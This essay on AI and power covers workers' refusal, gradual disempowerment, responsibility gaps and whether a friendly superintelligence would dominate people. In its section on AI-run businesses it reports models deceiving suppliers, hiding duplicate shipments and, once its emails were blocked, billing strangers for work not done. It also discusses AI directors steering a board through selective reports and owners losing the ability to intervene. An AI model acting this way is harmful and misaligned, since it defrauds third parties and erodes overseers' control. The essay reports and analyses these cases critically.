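An employee who objects to a plan can refuse to carry it out, resign, strike with others or leak the plan to a newspaper. Many also have a selfish reason to object, since the law can punish them personally.

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarizes labour process theory, which holds that employers have to control their workers but also need their initiative and cooperation. Staff who withhold their cooperation can bring an office almost to a standstill just by following every rule to the letter.

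In March 1920, refusals of this kind helped to defeat a coup in Germany. Right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Millions of workers went on strike, senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. Weber had observed that an occupying army only has to replace the top officials, but Kapp's failure shows that this works only if the other officials are willing to keep working. Refusal had also helped Kapp at first, when army commanders declined to defend the elected government.

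American air traffic controllers were less successful when about 13,000 of them went on strike in August 1981. Strikes by federal employees were illegal, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers who did not return within 48 hours. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept planes flying on a reduced schedule. Air travel depended on controllers as much as Kapp's government depended on civil servants, but Reagan could replace the strikers.

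Human members can act as an organization's conscience by refusing to take part in wrongdoing, but often they do not refuse. Storrs-Fox's philosophy paper *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known and significant risk of infection. Doctors, managers and politicians all contributed, and an inquiry found that the state then covered it up.

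AI systems can also refuse orders, as Claude sometimes did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a developer that dislikes a refusal can try to train it out of every copy at once, which no government could have done to Kapp's civil servants.

### When states and firms need people less

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this point to whole societies. They argue that AI could cause "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems could not work without them.

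A firm that needs skilled staff has to treat them well enough to keep them. A state needs wages to tax, soldiers who will obey and officials who will come to work. It also grows richer if its workers are healthy and educated, so even rulers who care nothing for children have a reason to build schools. If AI systems can do the same work for less, a firm that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that does not, so even reluctant managers have to replace people. The state then begins to collect its revenue from AI companies instead of from wages, and it may need fewer willing police officers to keep order.

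These changes can reinforce one another even if no AI system seeks power. Firms that no longer need workers can spend some of their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to resist.

Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Some political scientists think that governments with plenty of oil money are less accountable because they need less tax from their citizens, though others dispute this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them in those roles.

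### Owners, kings and strikers

Davidson (2025) objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax whatever the systems earned.

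Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence this way, but thinks a small number of owners, executives and officials would gain it. He thinks these few would lose power too only if the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they did not do what people wanted, because aligned AI advisers could warn them of the danger. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power to aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

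One reply is that property depends on a state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live entirely off shares would have no work to withhold if the state stopped protecting their property. People can also keep formal authority after they lose real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide what it collects. If a ministry's AI systems followed the ministry's rules rather than the minister's wishes, the minister might also have formal authority but little real power.

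The comparison with kings has a weakness, because kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war, lost it, and was executed. A minister who noticed in time that they were losing control of the ministry could also order someone to retrain its AI systems.

Davidson is persuasive about who would gain power, but his objection leaves much of the mechanism intact, because a worker who owns no shares loses the same bargaining power whether a few owners or a machine gains it. His objection matters more for the argument from precedent. In the future he expects, AI systems are tools of their owners, so workers' loss of power would not show that AI systems had gained any.

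Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička argues that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were. He also thinks countries will adopt AI at different speeds, so people in one may resist even if people in another do not.

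This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or happen everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers won limits on the studios' use of AI, but the studios still needed writers. A strike is likely to work best before AI can do the strikers' jobs, when many of them may not yet see a reason to strike.

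### Replacing an insurer's staff

A company can lose its human members one role at a time. At an insurer with 80 clerks, 15 managers and a board of five, for example, AI systems might replace the clerks, then the managers and finally the directors, and do each job as well as the people did. For many jobs this is still hypothetical. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

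Suppose the insurer's board decides to reject valid claims from customers who are unlikely to sue. Everyone in the company knows, and each person independently has a 2% chance of telling the regulator. If *n* people work there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table assumes that the AI systems never tell anyone.

| AI systems have replaced | People left | Chance that someone tells the regulator | Who holds the insurer's power? | Is it the same group agent? |
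|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 87% | The insurer, if realists are right | Yes |
| The clerks | 20 | 33% | The insurer, with a freer board | Yes |
| The clerks and managers | 5 | 10% | The insurer, with the AI managers gaining influence over the board | Probably |
| Everyone | 0 | 0% | The owners if they can easily replace the AI directors, and otherwise perhaps the AI directors | Doubtful |

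The percentages are only illustrative, since real employees influence one another and an AI system might report the scheme too. But the biggest drop comes when the clerks leave, although they never had a say in company policy. Replacing them gives the directors more power, because fewer people can now obstruct them, but gives the AI clerks none. This is a small-scale example of the concentration of power Davidson describes. The insurer remains the same group agent because its board makes decisions as before, just as it would after hiring a new human clerk.

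### Mixed groups of people and AI systems

After the first replacement, the insurer is what Storrs-Fox calls a mixed group, with both human and AI agents as members. If the AI clerks are not agents, they are only equipment. Storrs-Fox expects the Boeing of the future to have AI engineers, managers and quality inspectors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If so, many firms may remain mixed groups for a long time.

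Storrs-Fox doubts that the people left in a mixed group always form a group agent of their own, so the group's power may not belong to them. A company's left-handed employees have no goals and take no actions as a group, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI systems would not change that. His argument does not apply to the insurer's five directors, who already have a board. But if AI systems had replaced staff at random and left 20 people scattered across departments, those people might have no way to decide anything together. The company as a whole might then be the only group agent there.

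The people who remain also have to be in the right roles. Storrs-Fox thinks a group can understand moral matters through its human members, but can apply that understanding to a particular action only if people play a suitable part in it. In the insurer, a human clerk who reads a widow's letter can object to rejecting her claim, which a director who sees only the quarterly total cannot do.

The managers' departure makes this problem worse, because the directors now learn about their own company from AI systems' reports, much as Weber's absolute monarch depended on his officials for information. If those systems have goals of their own, they can influence the board by choosing what to report.

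AI may replace managers before it replaces the staff below them, since software can write a rota but cannot restock a shelf. Luna's shop in San Francisco works this way. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) describes how Claude, the model that managed the shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Claude was slow to act because the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Andon Labs, the startup behind the experiment, could have overruled the dismissal.

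### A company with no people in it

Whether the insurer survives the replacement of its directors depends partly on what makes it the agent it is. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* lists a 2025 lecture by the philosopher Kendy Hess called "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology". If structure makes an organization the agent it is, a program could replace any employee, and the insurer would remain the same agent as long as its rules and lines of authority stayed the same. This is compatible with Storrs-Fox's view, because the insurer could survive as an agent but lose its moral grasp, as a person can survive a brain injury that destroys their empathy.

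It also matters whether the AI directors differ from one another. If they are five different models that disagree about some questions, the board still has to combine their judgments, and the insurer may be a group agent made up entirely of AI systems. If they are copies of one model that read the same papers and always vote alike, the board in effect has one director with five votes, and the insurer is more like Salomon's company, which had no goals except his.

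The human owners would still have the legal right to dismiss the AI directors. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing staff with AI can also erode the human skills that an organization still relies on.

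As with the health ministry's hospital system, the AI directors would hold power of their own only if they had goals and the owners could not easily replace them. The owners could keep them replaceable by retaining some trained people and regularly practising a switch to another system. These precautions cost money, so owners facing competition may be tempted to drop them.

### Early tests of businesses without staff

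The last stage is no longer purely hypothetical. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged the company's agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. By June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that AI agents were running real businesses, hiring staff and passing government labour inspections. The startup Skyfall plans to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to try to double that company's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

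Attempts to have AI systems run businesses have had mixed results so far. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. This is weak evidence that AI systems can't run businesses, since few human founders would make a profit in three days.

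Models do better when given a simulated year to run a vending machine business. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol started with $500 and finished with an average of $14,428. But all three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an ordinary firm, a bookkeeper or warehouse worker would have to cooperate with such a policy, and might object.

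Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) shows what can happen without such people. Seven models each received $300 in real money, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked them. It then switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The providers could refuse to cooperate because even a business without staff needs other companies' services. But they could stop only the emails, and the researchers had to void the invoices themselves.

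## Responsibility and domination when the power holder is not a person

Qwen 3.8, the model that billed strangers for work it had not done, owned nothing it could have used to compensate them. The researchers had told it to make money but had not told it to commit fraud. If the invoices had done lasting harm, it would have been hard to say who was to blame. Courts and philosophers had already faced the same problem with companies.

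### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

On the night of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The captain had no light on the bridge to tell him whether they were closed, although other captains had asked the company for one. The official inquiry described the operator as "infected with the disease of sloppiness", as quoted in The Independent's *WHEN TRAGEDY STRIKES, WHO IS TO BLAME?*

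In 1990 the ferry company and seven people stood trial for manslaughter. The prosecution had to prove that the risk of sailing with open doors was obvious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge stopped the trial after 27 days because the risk "was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them". All eight defendants went free.

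List uses the disaster as an example of a responsibility gap, where an agent causes harm but the responsibility we can assign to people falls short. We can measure the shortfall by asking how responsible one person would have been for doing the same thing. Someone who personally ran a ferry line this carelessly would have deserved a lot of blame. But the carelessness came from many people, and none of them seemed to deserve nearly that much.

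List says that the law did not treat the company as something that could bear responsibility. That needs some qualification, because the company was one of the defendants. But the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains that before April 2008, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if a senior person who embodied it, its "controlling mind", was guilty too. Under the present law, a court can convict an organization because of the way its senior managers ran it, without finding any of them guilty.

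### When blaming the company makes sense

A gap does not by itself prove the company was responsible. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives the example of a freak stampede in a town centre, in which pedestrians injure one another although nobody did anything wrong. It would be pointless to blame the crowd just because no individual is to blame. Someone who thinks only individuals bear responsibility could see the ferry disaster in the same way.

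To blame the company, one has to show that it is the kind of thing that can bear responsibility. List proposes three conditions:

- **Moral agency.** It can judge what is right and wrong and act on those judgments.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It can choose between its options.

Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge a company's conduct with moral reasons and get a reasoned answer. A ferry company can also choose whether to install warning lights. Its managers had received the request for a light, so the company also had reasonable access to the relevant information.

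According to Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated*, a company can be fully responsible when its members are not, because they may have excuses that it lacks. This is a reason to punish the company even if a court can already convict the people who played a part. The captain's lawyer said that his client had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. Even if one crossing in 20,000 would end in disaster under those procedures, there would be a 5% chance of 60,000 safe crossings in a row. A captain who made 400 crossings a year could expect one disaster in fifty years, so he would learn little about the danger from experience. A company whose ships made 10,000 crossings a year could expect one every two years, so it would have much more reason to check.

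### Who answers for an AI system

People can be responsible for what a company or an AI system does, but List thinks this depends on the role they played:

| Role | In a company | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | A manager or official who knowingly and willingly carries out a decision | An operator who knowingly and willingly runs the system |
| Authorizing | A director, owner or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
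| Design | A founder, or someone else who shaped the organization | A manufacturer or software designer |

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of a learning machine cannot be responsible for behaviour they were unable to predict. Christian List doubts that unpredictability is enough to excuse them. He is surely right, since someone who lets a tiger loose in a town is responsible for the harm it does, even if they could not predict whom it would attack. But List thinks a gap in responsibility can remain if everyone involved took proper care and the system caused harm anyway.

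List proposes a licensing rule. In settings that society regards as high-stakes, such as medicine or war, regulators should permit an autonomous AI system only if it meets the three conditions for responsibility or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Either way, assets or insurance should be available to pay for any harm. He would apply a similar rule to powerful companies.

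It would be hard to build a system that met the conditions. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into a parked car, and nobody can anticipate every such situation. Developers could program moral rules into the car, which would make it easier to check, but philosophers have never managed to state those rules fully. Training the car on thousands of examples of good decisions may capture human judgment better, but it makes the car harder to verify. List is also sympathetic to a proposal that robots carry a recorder like an aircraft's, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

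For systems that are not moral agents, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. Suppose a diagnostic system does €500,000 of harm in one of every 10,000 cases, an average of €50 per case. A hospital that only had to show reasonable care might pay nothing. Under strict liability it would pay that average of €50, so it would gain from any safety measure that halved the risk and cost less than €25 per case.

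In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against some autonomous weapons on the grounds that nobody can punish a machine, while an officer who orders its use may have no control over what it then does. It would be unfair to blame the officer for that, but it would also be unfair to the victims if nobody were blamed. An officer could agree in advance to accept legal liability, and an insurer could cover the cost. This would compensate victims, but it would not remove the moral problem, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty of something they did not do.

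If a system could itself be responsible, the opposite danger is that people would blame it to protect themselves. Visala warns that manufacturers, users and programmers might all escape responsibility. List shares the concern and insists that nobody should get away with harm because "the algorithm did it". Blaming a machine does not logically excuse its makers, any more than convicting the ferry company would have excused its managers, but in practice it might, because a court or the public may stop looking once it has found a culprit. This is a good reason to keep owners strictly liable even if some AI systems become moral agents.

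### The case against blaming groups or robots

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, deny that companies or robots can be morally responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, they argue that a group is never autonomous enough to be responsible, because its members choose its purpose and decision procedure, and it can act only through things they do intentionally. Even if the group reaches a conclusion that no member shares, it does so because its members designed it to.

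This fits a company whose founders still run it, but an employee who joins a firm thirty years after its founding did not choose its purpose or procedures. Each member of the *Herald*'s crew controlled his own actions but not how everyone's actions combined.

Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that their argument about groups does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control. For robots, they use a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values other things more, until their dean has her secretly brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because of how Beth acquired her values.

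Hakli and Mäkelä compare engineering a robot to brainwashing Beth. They grant for the sake of argument that a robot could have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. It would still need a goal from its makers, such as maximizing a reward, to have any motive even to learn. They conclude that if the robot cannot get rid of that goal, the goal is not authentically its own and the robot is not responsible for what follows from it.

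One objection is that people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that what matters is the kind of outside influence, not whether there was any. But they also say that a compelled value need not come from another agent. Evolution gave people an aversion to pain that they cannot get rid of, and this seems to count as compulsion too. Their example of a mercenary who comes to doubt his values and becomes a peace activist provides a better contrast. If a robot could change that much, its having been built by engineers would be a weak reason to excuse it.

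Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, extend the argument to groups of people and machines. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot bear part of such a group's responsibility either. On this view, the AI clerks in the insurance company would bear none of the blame for rejecting valid claims, however much they contributed.

None of this counts against the claim that robots can hold power. If Beth became a government minister after the brainwashing, people might excuse her decisions, but they would still have to obey them.

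### Power without answerability

Lukes connects power with responsibility, but something can hold power by his test without being answerable for it. The test requires only that an agent could have acted otherwise and made a difference. This is close to List's condition of control, and something can meet it without being able to tell right from wrong. For example, a guard dog that lets some visitors cross a yard and keeps others out has a little power over them, but it is not a moral agent.

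Being answerable also involves two things that can come apart: the capacity to bear responsibility, and the existence of someone who can enforce it.

| Power holder | Can it bear responsibility? | Can others make it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A ferry company | Yes, if List is right | Yes, by fining it |
| An absolute monarch | Yes | No, short of a revolt |
| A guard dog | No | No, but its owner can pay |
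| An AI agent with goals but no assets | Only if it is a moral agent | No, but its owner can pay |

A fine influences a ferry company because the people who run it do not want to lose money. The fine also hurts shareholders and employees who may have done nothing wrong, which is a real objection to corporate punishment. But a company that expects to be fined for unsafe ships has a reason to install a warning light before an accident.

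Nobody can fine an AI agent that owns nothing. Its developer could retrain it or shut it down, which might prevent it from doing the same thing again. The prospect of this would deter the agent only if it understood and cared about what might happen. A legislature could also give AI systems assets to lose, as the plan for registered AI-run companies would. Until then, such an agent may be able to block a customer's account or dismiss a worker as effectively as a company can, with one less reason to be careful. An agent can hold power even if nobody can punish it, as absolute monarchs did.

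### Whether only agents dominate

Republican theorists object to domination even when it does no harm. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets the employee say anything, the employee speaks with the employer's permission. For Pettit, someone dominates another person by having the power to interfere at will in that person's basic liberties. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving the person about it.

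In Pettit's theory, only an agent can dominate, and it must know that it has the means to interfere, because otherwise it could not use them. The agent may be collective and need not be human. A company can therefore dominate people if it is a group agent, and so could an AI system that was an agent and understood what it was able to do. Niko Kolodny's rival theory would rule this out. He thinks the more basic wrong is subordination, or having a lower rank than someone else. Because he thinks only human beings can rank above one another, he considers it a category mistake to call a person the inferior of a company. He accepts that people may also object to being subject to an alien power, which is probably how he would describe their complaint against a powerful machine.

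Other republicans think that social structures dominate people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to nineteenth-century labour republicans. A worker who owns no land or tools can turn down any particular boss but has to work for one of them. The worker is unfree even before taking a job, when there is no boss to blame.

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke connects domination with status. She imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a moment the robber can do what he likes to his victim, even beat him to death. But the law and customs of the time treat the robber as property, and Gädeke concludes that he is the one who is dominated. In her view, the system that gives one man a lower standing than another also dominates, even when no individual can interfere. Rafeeq Hasan goes further and claims that individuals as such never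 dominate.

Pettit and Lovett answer that such systems give agents the power to dominate but do not themselves dominate anyone. Hasan calls this the facilitation view and objects that it makes a slaveholder essentially the same as a bandit, since both have unchecked power over someone. Pettit and Lovett could reply that the slaveholder's power is far greater, because it lasts for years and the police help enforce it. The worker without a boss is a harder case for them. They can say that the worker is likely to end up under someone's domination, but not that anyone dominates the worker now.

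### Workers whose manager is an algorithm

In some warehouses and delivery firms, software sets each worker's workload and can cut the hours of those who fall below its efficiency standard, or dismiss them. Workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. They are as dependent as they would be under a harsh foreman, even though there may be no person in that role.

If only agents can dominate, the company is the most likely culprit. It installed the software, knows what the software can do, and could reverse a dismissal. The software is a tool, unless it has goals and knows what power it has. On the structural view, one can call this domination without identifying an agent. If every warehouse in the region uses similar software, a worker who resigns will soon be working under the same rules. The first view suggests a right to appeal to a human manager, which would limit one company's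 power, while the structural view suggests a law on scheduling or better unemployment pay, which would help workers whichever company they joined.

Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's theory more broadly and concludes that AI systems dominate everyone in a digital society, because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems and ineffective regulation means that nobody can hold them to account. But on Pettit's theory only agents can dominate, so for many of these systems it would be better to accuse the companies that run them of domination. Maas traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach that social and economic structures make possible, and this explanation fits the structural view of domination better than it fits Pettit's theory.

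An algorithm could make workers freer in one respect. Lovett used to argue that power does not dominate people if known and reliably enforced rules constrain it. On this view, software that applied a published standard to everyone would be better than a foreman who punished people he disliked. In warehouses, however, the software may generate its own standards. Lovett also had to accept that a racist regime might stop dominating people if it followed its own rules strictly enough, though it would still oppress them. Most republicans find this hard to believe and would ask whether workers have any control over the rules.

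A more capable AI manager could itself dominate employees, even if its company could overrule it, as Andon Labs could have overruled Claude when it dismissed the shop worker in San Francisco. A plantation overseer dominated the people under him even though the owner could dismiss him. The owner's control limited the overseer only for the owner's benefit, and the enslaved people had no control at all. In the same way, an AI manager that is an agent and knows its power can dominate employees who have no effective right of appeal, even if it always obeys the company.

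### Why a kind superintelligence would still dominate

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, people who were lucky might become their pets. Many AI theorists have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people in almost every area, friendly to humanity. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not be enough:

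1. People should want to be free, and they are free only if nothing dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they cannot check it, even if it always treats them well.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and they could not check it, even if it were friendly.

Therefore, people should not want a superintelligence to exist, even a friendly one.

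The second premise comes from Pettit, who gives the example of a rider who lets the reins hang loose. The horse can go where it likes, but only while the rider is willing to let it. Sparrow adds that people who depended on a machine in this way would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans without worrying how it might react.

He takes the third premise from the people he criticizes. They worry about making AI friendly because they believe a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Someone who thinks people could keep control of it can reject the premise, but would then have less need for the machine to be friendly.

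Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would give them only part of what freedom requires. Power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that its holders have to listen and that others can stop them if the reasons are not good enough. Nobody could stop a superintelligence, even if it listened perfectly.

A more ambitious suggestion is to build an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain at its mercy. Pettit is nearly as strict about humans. He thinks self-restraint reduces a person's domination of others only if it disables that person in the way a deep neurosis does. An AI that could not form certain desires might meet that condition. But Sparrow doubts that such a machine would be an agent, that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence,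 and that its fixed idea of people's interests would continue to match their actual interests.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. His goodness would not help, because one of the argument's premises is that benevolence does not prevent domination. So anyone who accepts the argument should also want God not to exist. Luck thinks that people who would welcome God's existence have to reject one of the premises.

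He also answers Sparrow's doubt about agency by arguing that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. This seems right, but it doesn't address Sparrow's other two doubts about built-in limits.

Luck rejects the first premise, that people should want nothing to dominate them. He imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against people's interests would let this happen, so Luck prefers one that dominates them and could prevent it. He concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. Similarly, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children cannot get intimate and adequate care unless their parents have some unchecked power over them,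 so parents should dominate their children as little as they can rather than not at all.

These examples show that freedom from domination is not the only thing people should value, but they are weaker evidence that people should accept a ruler they can never remove. Parents lose most of their power when the child grows up, and until then a court can take the child away. The story about the aliens is persuasive because Luck tells us that the AI is right. In reality, people would have to judge whether the AI was right before they gave up the ability to stop it, and they might be wrong. An AI also differs from a perfectly good God, because it could turn out to have the wrong goals and people have to decide whether to build it.

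Luck therefore weakens the conclusion that people should never want a superintelligence, but he accepts that it would dominate them. He is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. The two disagree more about whether anything could make such a future worth accepting than about what it would be like.

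### A state that citizens can check

States also have far more power than any citizen, but republicans do not want to abolish them. A citizen who thinks a tax is unfair can go to court, protest, or vote for a party that promises to repeal it. Sparrow thinks the ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow the government if all this fails and it becomes a tyranny. A friendly superintelligence might collect the same tax and spend it better, but it would still dominate people because they could not effectively do any of these things.

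The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because one voter has hardly any control over a large state, and someone in a permanent minority may be no more able to change the law than to persuade a machine. Pettit has to say that an equal share in controlling the state is enough for freedom, however small that share is. Simpson's objection about unorganized groups also applies, since the citizens who might overthrow a tyrant have no procedure for acting together.

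A human tyrant needs people's cooperation, and they can refuse it. Kapp lost power in four days, without any court or election, because officials and workers would not cooperate. A superintelligence that could run its own power stations and repair its own machines would not depend on people in this way. A human government might also stop depending on them if AI systems did the work of its police and soldiers. Citizens could still vote the government out, but whether it left office might then depend on whose orders the AI systems followed.
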